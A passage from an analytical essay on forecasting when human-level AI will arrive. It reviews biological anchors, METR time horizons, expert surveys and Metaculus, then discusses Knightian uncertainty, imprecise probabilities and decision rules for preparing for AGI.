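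AI makes less difference to faster-than-light travel, because no amount of intelligence will help if relativity is right that nothing can travel faster than light. If relativity has a flaw, better physicists, human or artificial, would find and exploit it sooner. In the table of illustrative figures, this might raise the chance of building a drive, given such a flaw, from 0.1% to 1%. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the overall probability would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

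## Artificial intelligence since 2021

In 2021, Alexander wanted to consult line graphs, expert opinion and prediction markets as evidence. Most of the dates these sources gave for human-level AI have since moved at least a decade closer.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The most detailed trend line of the time was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, then asked when somebody could afford that much. Alexander described her method in *Biological Anchors*, a post of 2022:

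1. From estimates of the brain's computing power, she guessed that a human-level AI would need about 10¹⁶ operations a second to run.
2. She assumed that each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside a model) would account for about ten of those operations. The model would then have 10¹⁵ parameters, compared with about 10¹¹ for GPT-3.
3. She used the record of earlier machine-learning projects to estimate how much computation it takes to train a model of that size.
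4. She projected the growth of budgets, the fall in chip prices and the improvement of algorithms, and looked for the year in which they would together make the training possible.

The brain was only one of five anchors. Another was all the computation in animal nervous systems over evolution. Her weighted average put the median date in the early 2050s.

Alexander reviewed the report in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of its forecast with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra had been nearly right about spending and chip prices. But she had expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient, so the same result took a third of the computation a year later. She had expected effective computation, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but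 it grew 10.7-fold.

Alexander says the model has to cross about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, that takes 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes 12. This calculation is cruder than the real model, but it shows how one wrong rate can move the answer by a decade. When Crox put the newer rates into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

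Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months, a gain in efficiency of about 70% a year. She lowered the rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad task. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this number than on any other main input. Even so, her report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median Alexander now considers current.

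Alexander sees this as encouraging for forecasters because correcting one or two inputs repairs the model. He adds that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving roughly the answer given by the most plausible one. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that averaging helps only when each estimate is related to the truth. If a calculation has five factors and each is wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is usually within a factor of about five of the right answer, but the errors don't cancel if one factor is irrelevant. More than 90% of the evolutionary anchor comes from nematode worms, whose computation probably has nothing to do with how hard it is to build an AGI.

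Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422* that a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, had found a similar weakness in the brain anchor. To guess how much less efficient AI would be than a brain, Cotra compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same figure twenty years earlier or later, so they contained little information about AI in 2020.

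The critics are right that 2030 isn't yet a success for the method. Crox corrected the measurable inputs, but the amount of computation AGI needs is still a guess that nobody can check until AGI exists.

### Time horizons and the capabilities index

Forecasters now rely less on comparisons with the brain and more on what AI systems can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, to measure how long each task takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR considered measurements above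 that length unreliable because its set contained too few long tasks.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the same model's horizon was much shorter, at 3 hours and 6 minutes, when it had to succeed 80% of the time.

To get a date for AGI from this trend, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon AGI needs. If it needs a working month, about 160 hours, the horizon has to double a little over three times from 16 hours. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, which puts a one-month horizon in early 2028. If AGI needs a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double about seven times, which puts AGI in 2030. Requiring a horizon twelve times longer therefore delays the date by only two years. A forecaster who doubts that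 any horizon on such tasks amounts to AGI will learn much less from the trend.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at about 126 (*AI capabilities progress has sped up*) and the best model of September 2026 at 167 (*GPT-6 Astra*). The index helps measure the pace of progress, but no score on it marks human level, so it can't be used alone to estimate when AI will reach that level.

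The latest measurements suggest that AI progress is accelerating. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR investigation at Anthropic from November 2026. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the work of building better ones.) METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released, so someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump. Outsiders also can't check the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters most for whether the acceleration will last, because Anthropic removed it from the published report.

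### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about "high-level machine intelligence". Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them for it. When Alexander wrote, the latest survey was from 2016, and its combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the most recent one, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

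AI Impacts published this latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so the answers don't reflect almost two years of progress. It invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less, which may make the survey's dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about their field.

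The wording of the question matters far more than any of this. AI Impacts also asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the latest survey, the 50% date for that is 2098, which is 56 years later than the 50% date for machines that could do every task. The order makes no sense, since an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The researchers don't know why the gap is so large. As in the experiments on partitions, people seem to give different answers to nearly the same question when its wording brings different cases to mind.

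This weakens Alexander's claim that expert opinion raised his estimate. In the 2022 survey, researchers who were asked about occupations gave an even chance that all of them would be automated by 2164, and so less than an even chance by 2100. Even the current date, 2098, almost exactly matches Alexander's 50-50 estimate. He could reply that he meant "human level", which is closer to the question about tasks. But nobody has shown that the answers about tasks are better, although AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people report them far more often. It proposes combining the answers to both questions.

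### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost.

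The median expert said 80%. Experts then estimated when it would happen, assuming it does. Their median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80% and gave 2047.

These dates make the forecasts sound earlier than they are, because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100. The experts' chance by 2050 is roughly 40% (half of 80%), and it reaches 50% only around 2057. The question is also about what the panel will say, which isn't quite the same as whether AGI will exist. A panelist might expect AGI in 2045 but expect her colleagues to argue about the definition until 2050. The institute had to correct an earlier report that presented answers of this kind as plain probabilities, a problem that readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out.

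The panel may underestimate short-term progress. The experts expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview came within twenty minutes of that in the first half of May, before the survey had closed. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, but at seven months per doubling, the trend would reach eight hours early in 2027. One good result doesn't refute a forecast for 2050, but if the experts' dates are consistent, they must expect the trend to slow soon.

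### Metaculus

Alexander wrote of prediction markets, but he quoted Metaculus, a forecasting platform where users compete for accuracy without betting money. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, he cited it on the risk of an AI catastrophe, not on when AGI would arrive. Its users gave a 25% chance of a terrible global catastrophe this century and a 23% chance that AI would be involved if one happened, which multiplies to about 6%.

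Metaculus has two questions about AGI. The stricter one, on the first "general AI system", includes a long conversation test and the assembly of a model car, so it requires some robotics ability. The other, on "weakly general AI", requires only tests on a computer. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, the median for the stricter question was 2062 in 2020. Metaculus's list of AGI questions (July 2026) showed October 2032 for the stricter question, with about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for the weaker one, with about 1,800.

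| Source and milestone | 50% date around 2021 | Latest 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, AGI | early 2050s | 2030, with newer inputs to a later version |
| AI Impacts survey, every task | 2061 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, every occupation | 2164 (in 2022) | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | no panel yet | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 2062 | 2032 |

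The dates in the latest forecasts span 68 years, even though the forecasters can all see the same AI systems. Part of the spread comes from differing definitions. An AI that does most office work could arrive long before machines that can do every job, including plumbing and surgery.

### Alexander's estimate in 2026

In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post, Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In 2021 he had said only that he wouldn't go below 50% for 2100. His 2045 figure implies a chance of at least 75% by 2100, which takes a Bayes factor of at least 3 if he started from even odds. It also implies at least 75% by 2071, the end of the fifty-year period Souf had asked about.

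The comparison isn't exact, because "90% of knowledge-work jobs" is a more definite target than "human level" and doesn't include physical work. But his reasons have changed along with his numbers. In 2021 he thought the human system of motivation and attention was the most likely obstacle. In 2026 he still lists a lack of agency among AI's main limitations, but he thinks METR's graph and similar evidence show agency improving fast enough to reach human level around the early end of his range.

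He also gives reasons why it might take longer. Progress may be harder at the top of the human range, where there is less data to learn from. AI may need a form of continuous learning that scratchpads can't replace, and a shortage of computing power around 2028 may slow research. For dates after 2045 he mainly cites the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

Unlike the estimate of 50% by 2100, his three figures also define a distribution over dates, so others can criticize its shape. He gives the same probability to the year and a half up to the end of 2027 as to the next seven years combined, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that the most likely scenario has AGI around 2031.

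### How independent the sources are

Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with which he worked on the scenario described in *Introducing AI 2027*. The group's main milestone is an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computation reaching this milestone would take. Alexander also cites METR's graph. METR, the AI Futures Project and Alexander are therefore not three independent sources, because all three draw on METR's tasks.

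The other sources overlap less directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists clearly knew about METR's results, because they forecast them in the same survey in which they gave their dates for AGI. Metaculus users can read anything published. The AI Impacts survey overlaps least, because its respondents answered in December 2024, before METR published its first time horizons in the spring of 2025. But they had seen ChatGPT and its successors, which probably explains much of the twelve-year jump between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

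These sources disagree, which shows that they don't simply copy one another. For example, the experts wouldn't put their median at 2050 if they were copying METR. But the sources all respond to the same advance in language models, so if that advance is misleading, they will all be wrong.

The overlap matters most to someone who starts with a low credence. If trend lines, experts and forecasting platforms each have a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of AGI by 2100, a credence of 5% rises to 59% if the three sources are independent, but only to 14% if they all reflect the same evidence.

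### The sceptics' case

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam disputed the trend lines themselves in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calls AI's abilities in real work "impressive but also dramatically inferior to those projected by influential AI forecasts". METR needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and Naam argues that this selects clear-cut tasks and leaves out most of the messiness of real jobs. He finds much shorter task lengths in the figures OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

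This objection is serious because it uses measurements from inside the companies rather than general doubts about computers. Its scope is limited, though, because five months is a short period and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Both findings may be true, since models could be improving faster on benchmarks while each improvement helps office work less. If Naam is right, forecasters should expect AGI some years later, but his figures give little reason to think it won't arrive in the 74 years left until 2100.

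Another objection is that AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, gives the results of an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. About 52% said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough. This matters more for the 2100 estimate, because a missing idea could take any length of time. But many of the same people must expect the breakthrough soon, since two thirds of the sample said that AGI already exists or will within five years. Only 4% said it is impossible. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much.

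Forecasters who expect AGI very soon have also changed their minds repeatedly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median for an "intelligence explosion" from 2027 to 2028 while the group was preparing its scenario. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the group, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the group titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A sceptic can fairly call such dates fragile, but the changes went in both directions, as we should expect from people who respond to evidence and don't simply postpone a failed prophecy.

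### How much the prior still matters

Suppose a forecaster treats everything since 2021 as one body of evidence with a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of AGI by 2100. This figure is illustrative and represents strong evidence.

| Credence before the evidence | After a factor of 3 | After a factor of 20 | After a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 14% | 51% | 84% |
| 20% | 43% | 83% | 96% |
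| 50% | 75% | 95% | 99% |

If the evidence raises the odds of AGI by 2100 twentyfold, someone who started at 5% ends at 51%, and someone who started at 50% ends at 95%. They still differ by 44 percentage points, about as much as before. In relative terms, they now disagree more about the chance of no AGI by then. The first person's estimate of that chance was about twice the second's before the evidence and is about ten times the second's afterwards.

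The row for 20% starts from Davidson's estimate, so the factor applied to it should leave out the growth in computing power.

A forecaster can set an upper limit on the factor by assuming that AGI won't arrive by 2100. She then estimates the probability that AI in 2026 would be able to write software for hours at a time and be improving as fast as it is. The factor can't exceed 1 divided by her estimate, because the probability of the same evidence if AGI does arrive by 2100 is at most 1. If her estimate is one in three, her factor is at most 3. A factor of 20 requires an estimate of one in twenty or less.

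People thinking of the history of aviation will give the higher answer, while those who think AI has already done most of the things that were supposed to be hard will give the lower one. No survey or graph contains this number. It depends on how often technologies that get this far stop short, so estimating it is nearly the same as estimating the prior.

### Forecasts that moved and a question that is still open

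All this evidence is about what people expect. It is still unknown whether human-level AI will exist by 2100, and the question can be settled before then only if such AI is built. So neither Alexander's 50% nor Souf's millionth of a percent has a Brier score yet.

The movement of the dates is also weaker evidence than it looks. The AI Impacts median came 19 years closer over surveys eight years apart, but that does not justify extending the trend to predict a median of 2037 in the next survey and 2032 in the one after. A forecaster who expects new evidence to bring her date forward should bring it forward now. If her present estimate already includes everything she knows, she should expect later evidence to raise her probability as much as to lower it, on average. A long run of changes in one direction suggests either that researchers kept underestimating the pace or that several surprises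 happened to point the same way, but neither explanation implies that the next surprise will also bring the date forward.

In the Cybernews poll, 22% of the researchers said that AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is far more demanding, since it covers every mainly non-physical occupation and requires the system to outperform nine out of ten professionals. In *AI #197*, from December 2026, Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. He thought it was more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful, and he mostly kept using another model.

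So a reader in 2026 could say that AGI exists, that it is eight years away, or that it will take until the 2050s, and cite a published definition or forecast for each. Alexander's 2021 question had no definition, so a forecaster could change her answer from "not yet" to "yes" without learning anything new about AI.

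## Knightian uncertainty and the single number

Alexander ended his 2021 answer to Souf by conceding that there was a great deal of Knightian uncertainty about AGI, but he kept his estimate at 50% or above. Whether these positions are consistent depends on what "Knightian uncertainty" means. Some people think it leaves a forecaster's estimate unchanged, some think it calls for a range of probabilities, and others think it makes the estimate worthless.

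### Knight's distinction

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) to explain why businesses make profits. A champagne producer knows that some bottles will burst in the cellar. Because the share hardly changes from year to year, he can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight called this measurable uncertainty "risk". He kept "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others and count, such as a decision to build a factory for a new product. If businesses faced only risks, competition would push prices down to costs and leave no profit, so he thought that profit came from uncertainty.

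AGI by 2100 is more like the factory than the bottles. Knight wrote that even under uncertainty, a businessman makes the best estimate he can, and probably also estimates how likely that estimate is to be right. But he has no method that would oblige an insurer to accept his figure. Alexander can concede Knightian uncertainty in this sense and still say 50%, as long as he doesn't expect Souf to accept that figure. Later writers often use the term for a stronger claim, that no probability is meaningful in such cases.

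### The weight of evidence

Keynes's treatise on probability, published the same year, describes what Knight's businessman lacks, which Keynes called the weight of the argument. New evidence adds weight whether it makes a claim more or less probable. Keynes compared an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with an urn whose proportions are unknown. The probability of drawing white is one half for both, but that figure has more weight for the first urn. Keynes said he wasn't sure how important weight was.

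Beta distributions show the difference, as one of Leong's readers suggested. Under a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, the next trial has probability *a*/(*a* + *b*) of succeeding. Each success then adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 1 to *b*. Laplace's uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).

| What the forecaster has seen | Credence in the next success, Beta(1, 1) | Credence in the next success, Beta(100, 100) |
|---|---|---|
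| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| One success | 67% | 50.2% |
| Ten successes in a row | 92% | 52% |

Probability theory can therefore represent the weight of evidence behind a probability. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) priors both give the next trial a 50% chance of success, but observing one success has a Bayes factor of 2 for success on the following trial under the first prior and 1.01 under the second. Similarly, two forecasters who both publish 50% for AGI by 2100 can disagree greatly about how far an impressive new model should move their estimates.

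Alexander doesn't think the number has to show such a difference. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), he asks for the probability of heads for a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process that might be a coin, a roulette wheel or an election with outcomes arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. He answers 50% each time, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes and not how much anyone knows. He compares this with answering "no" both when asked whether vaccines cause autism and when asked whether drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of good studies support the first answer, while the second rests only on the fact that it would be strange if monkey blood caused autism. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask that separately.

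He is right about a single bet that must be made now, but a forecaster who can wait also needs to know how much her estimate is likely to change. Suppose she gives AGI a 50% probability and expects next year's evidence to move her estimate to either 10% or 90%. Postponing an expensive decision for a year would then be worthwhile. If she expects her estimate to move only to 49% or 51%, she would gain almost nothing by waiting.

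### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg showed in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that many people don't treat all probabilities of one half alike. In one of his examples, people can win $100 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random from either of two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't care which colour they guess, but they would rather draw from the urn whose proportions they know.

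Another of his urns leads to a sharper contradiction. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and someone draws one ball.

| Bet | Prize if red | Prize if black | Prize if yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly prefer A to B and D to C. Preferring A to B makes sense only if red is more likely than black. But C and D are A and B with a prize added for yellow, so preferring D to C makes sense only if black is more likely than red. No set of probabilities fits both choices. People choose A and D because they know the chance of winning, which is one third for A and two thirds for D. Ellsberg reported that the statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms these choices violate, had made them too.

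A person with the same attitude would rather bet on a coin flip than on AGI by 2100, and would also rather bet on a coin flip than against it. If all the prizes are equal, no single credence justifies both preferences, because her credences for and against AGI by 2100 would both have to be below 50%, and they must add up to 100%.

The American decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that someone facing the urn with unknown proportions can toss a coin to decide which colour to name. She then has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so she has no reason to pay extra for the urn with known proportions. But this works only if she is free to choose a side. A government can choose whether to prepare for AGI, but it can't toss a coin to decide whether AGI would hurt it by arriving or by failing to arrive.

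### Ranges in place of numbers

Someone with an imprecise credence has a set or range of probabilities instead of one number. The philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of the idea, argues that when the evidence is thin or ambiguous, we should decline to assign exact probabilities rather than divide our belief evenly among the possibilities. We can picture such a person's beliefs as a committee whose members each have an exact credence. The person thinks AGI is more likely than a coin landing heads only if every member does.

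Slightly raising the prize on a bet can show whether someone's credence is a range rather than a single number. Someone might have no preference between a bet that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2100 and one that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. If her credence in AGI by 2100 is exactly 50%, raising the AGI prize to $101 should make her prefer that bet, because it is now worth $50.50 instead of $50. Most people would still feel unable to choose, which suggests that they had not judged AGI by 2100 to be exactly as likely as heads.

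Each member of the committee updates on evidence by multiplying her own odds by the Bayes factor. Suppose their probabilities range from 10% to 90% and the Bayes factor is 9. The lowest odds go from 1:9 to 1:1 and the highest from 9:1 to 81:1, so the range narrows to between 50% and 99%. Evidence can also widen a range. With a Bayes factor of 20, a range of 1% to 10% becomes 17% to 69%. In both cases the ratio of the highest odds to the lowest stays the same, so evidence never brings the members' odds proportionally closer together as long as they agree on the Bayes factor.

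A person who knows nothing at all might be represented by a committee whose members hold every probability between 0 and 1. After evidence with a Bayes factor of 9, the member who was at 10% moves to 50%, but another moves from 1.2% to 10% and takes her place. Every other value is refilled in the same way, so the committee still covers everything between 0 and 1, and it would do so even after a factor of a million. A person who expresses complete ignorance this way can't learn from evidence, whereas a forecaster who starts at 50% learns from the first piece.

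For repeated trials, the statistician Peter Walley's solution is to exclude the priors that evidence barely moves. For example, we could admit only Beta priors in which *a* and *b* add up to 2. In 1956, these priors put the chance of AGI arriving in the first year anywhere between 0 and 1. After 65 years of failure, they all put the chance of it arriving in the next year below 3%. Their estimates for arrival by 2100 still run from just above 0 to 79%, so the evidence narrows the range but leaves it wide. Somebody also has to choose the total of 2, just as Davidson had to choose a first-trial probability.

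In recent essays, Anthony DiGiovanni also argues against always having a best guess. He thinks that when the available information doesn't warrant a definite answer, a person may decline to say whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely. "Equally likely" is itself a definite answer, so on his view "I have no idea" doesn't mean 50%. He treats this as separate from the question of how indefinite our beliefs about particular practical matters should be. So his argument allows a range of probabilities for AGI but doesn't show how wide it should be.

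### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga, another philosopher, objects that people with ranges can turn down free money. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), he offers two bets, one right after the other, and announces both in advance. Applied to AGI by 2100, they would be:

- Bet A loses $10 if AGI arrives and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if AGI arrives and loses $10 if it doesn't.

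Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. A person with a single credence *p* never refuses both, because at least one is always attractive. Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars to her and bet B is worth 25*p* − 10, so A is attractive when *p* is below 60% and B when it is above 40%. But for someone whose range runs from 10% to 90%, each bet is worth anything from −$7.50 to $12.50. If she is allowed to refuse any bet that some member of the committee dislikes, she may refuse A and then B.

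Defenders of ranges answer that she should look ahead. Once she has taken A, adding B replaces a gamble with a certain $5, so even a very cautious person would take B. She can foresee this, so she takes A as well. Elga objects that rules that judge whole sequences of choices let a bet she has already refused affect whether she may refuse the present one, even though the earlier bet no longer affects what she can win or lose.

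Looking ahead works if she knows what is coming, as Elga's bettor does. In ordinary life people often don't, so someone with a range of credences may well miss opportunities that were safe when taken together. But even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't favour 50%, because any sharp credence passes his test, including 1% and 99%.

### Preparing for a technology

Suppose a government can spend $40 billion now to prepare for AGI. If AGI arrives by 2100, the preparations would reduce the harm from $100 billion to $30 billion. If it doesn't, the money is wasted. These figures are invented.

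| Choice | Total cost if AGI arrives | Total cost if it doesn't | Expected cost at 50% | Highest expected cost for a range of 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | $70 billion | $40 billion | $55 billion | $67 billion |
| Wait | $100 billion | $0 | $50 billion | $90 billion |

An official who gives AGI a 50% chance and minimizes expected cost will wait. An official whose estimate ranges from 10% to 90% may instead maximize the minimum expected value, a rule the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989. She finds the worst expected result of each choice within that range and picks the choice whose worst result is best, so she prepares.

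Preparing makes sense if the chance of AGI is above 4/7, or about 57%. The cautious official acts as if it were 90%, the top of her range. If her range had run from 10% to 50%, she would have waited. She has avoided defending a 50% estimate, but her decision depends on the upper end of her range, which may be just as hard to defend.

If the preparations cost only $10 billion, both officials would prepare, because preparing is worthwhile at any chance above one in seven. Alexander's 50% and Davidson's 20% both justify preparing, while Souf's millionth of a percent does not. When preparation is cheap, a forecaster needs to know only whether the probability is above a modest threshold.

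A more permissive rule, called maximality, forbids a choice only if another is better for every probability in the range. It would allow the official with the wide range to wait even when preparing costs $10 billion, because waiting is slightly cheaper at a probability of 10%. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen uses this rule to question the priorities of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their resources. He argues that the indirect effects of our actions are so important and so hard to foresee that the rule is in tension with many of their rankings of causes. Maximality doesn't require more confidence than the evidence supports, but it often doesn't determine which option to choose.

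### Soares against the worst-case rule

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks none of this needs a special kind of uncertainty. In *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule*, he argues against the claim that MMEU, the worst-case rule, is cautious. He imagines two boxes, each with two drawers, and a player who must choose drawer A or drawer B without knowing which box she faces.

| Box | Drawer A | Drawer B |
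|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (worth $3 on average) | $2 for certain |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (worth $5 on average) | $10 for certain |

Suppose she has Knightian uncertainty about which box she has but trusts the odds inside it. Drawer A is worth at least $3 on average and drawer B at least $2, so under the worst-case rule she opens A and has a 99% chance of losing $1,000. If she gave each box a probability of one half, A would be worth $4 on average and B $6, so she would open B and take the certain gain. The worst-case rule protects her only against the uncertainty she labels Knightian, and doesn't limit the risk she takes on odds she trusts.

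Soares thinks caution belongs in how we value outcomes. A person who would be ruined by losing a million dollars can refuse a bet for that reason, whatever her credence is. He adds an example of someone who thinks a tennis match has already been decided, but has Knightian uncertainty about whether her credence in one player should be 0% or 100%. She would refuse to bet on either player even at a billion to one, and evidence would never narrow her range. He still accepts the worst-case rule as a rough guide for people, because they tend to be overconfident and usually need their last dollar more than their first.

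His general advice is to widen one's error bars, expect surprises and then act on the best number available, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is good advice, but it gives no reason to prefer 50%. An official who declines to spend the $40 billion behaves like someone whose credence is below 57%. Her credence could be 50%, 20% or 1%, and she doesn't need to know which, because acting only requires her to come down on one side of the threshold.

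### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Most of the recent argument about Knightian uncertainty and AI concerns catastrophe, which is a different question from when AGI will arrive. Someone can be sure that AGI will exist by 2050 and still have no idea what it will do.

The economist Tyler Cowen took roughly this position in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He argued that most living Americans have known only physical safety under American dominance and have never lived through radical technological change, which AI was about to bring. Nobody foresaw the effects of printing when it began, and he thought nobody could foresee the effects of AI either. In his view, people who reason their way to human extinction are fooling themselves, because destruction is easier to describe than a working future. He recommended "radical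 agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is unlikely, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had gone from having no idea what would happen to assuming that it would be fine. He considered three arguments that might connect the two. Cowen might mean that things which kill everyone are very rare, so the starting estimate should be near zero. Alexander answered that the estimate depends on what one counts. None of about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which gives a frequency near 0%, but a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which gives one near 100%. Cowen might instead be counting extinction as one scenario among many, which Alexander answered with the example of the alien starship. Or he might believe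 that something has no chance of happening if nobody can prove it will. In response, Alexander recalled doctors who said early in the Covid-19 pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet done a study.

These objections show that ignorance isn't reassuring. But Alexander's extracts left out the part of Cowen's post that explains why anyone should go ahead with AI when it may end in catastrophe. Cowen argued that the calm period is ending anyway, so the choice is between chaos with the benefits of AI and chaos without them. He also doubted that countries would cooperate to slow AI down, and preferred that Americans lead. This is a real argument, and it doesn't depend on extinction being improbable. But even if we can't preserve the present, it doesn't follow that every way of leaving it is equally risky, and a slower or more careful route may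 exist.

Cowen also broke his own rule when he wrote that the good from radical technological change would considerably outweigh the bad. That is a forecast about the long-term effects he thought nobody could foresee. If agnosticism rules out predicting disaster, it also rules out predicting a net benefit.

In the same post, Alexander said that people had committed the fallacy about arrival dates for years by treating their ignorance of when AGI would come as a reason to think it was far away. He pointed out that when we have no idea when something will happen, the answer is sometimes "soon". That is a fair warning, but "sometimes" is compatible with a probability of 5%, and the rule about bloxors was still his only basis for going from ignorance to a probability of one half.

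### Numbers for events that happen once

By 2024 Alexander was defending a broader claim than the 50-50 default. *In Continued Defense* argues that people should be able to give probabilities for unique events at all. Alexander imagines experts who conclude that people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. Reaching Pluto by then is very unlikely, and so is reaching the Andromeda galaxy, but Andromeda would also require overturning known physics. We could invent more adverbs for these differences, but percentages express them better. If a team of proven forecasters says that a president has a 17% chance of impeachment, a trader who relies on their number will do better in the long run than one who adds five percentage points to it. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number the chance of the event. The argument is much weaker for AGI by 2100, since no forecaster has a track record on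 predictions that far ahead.

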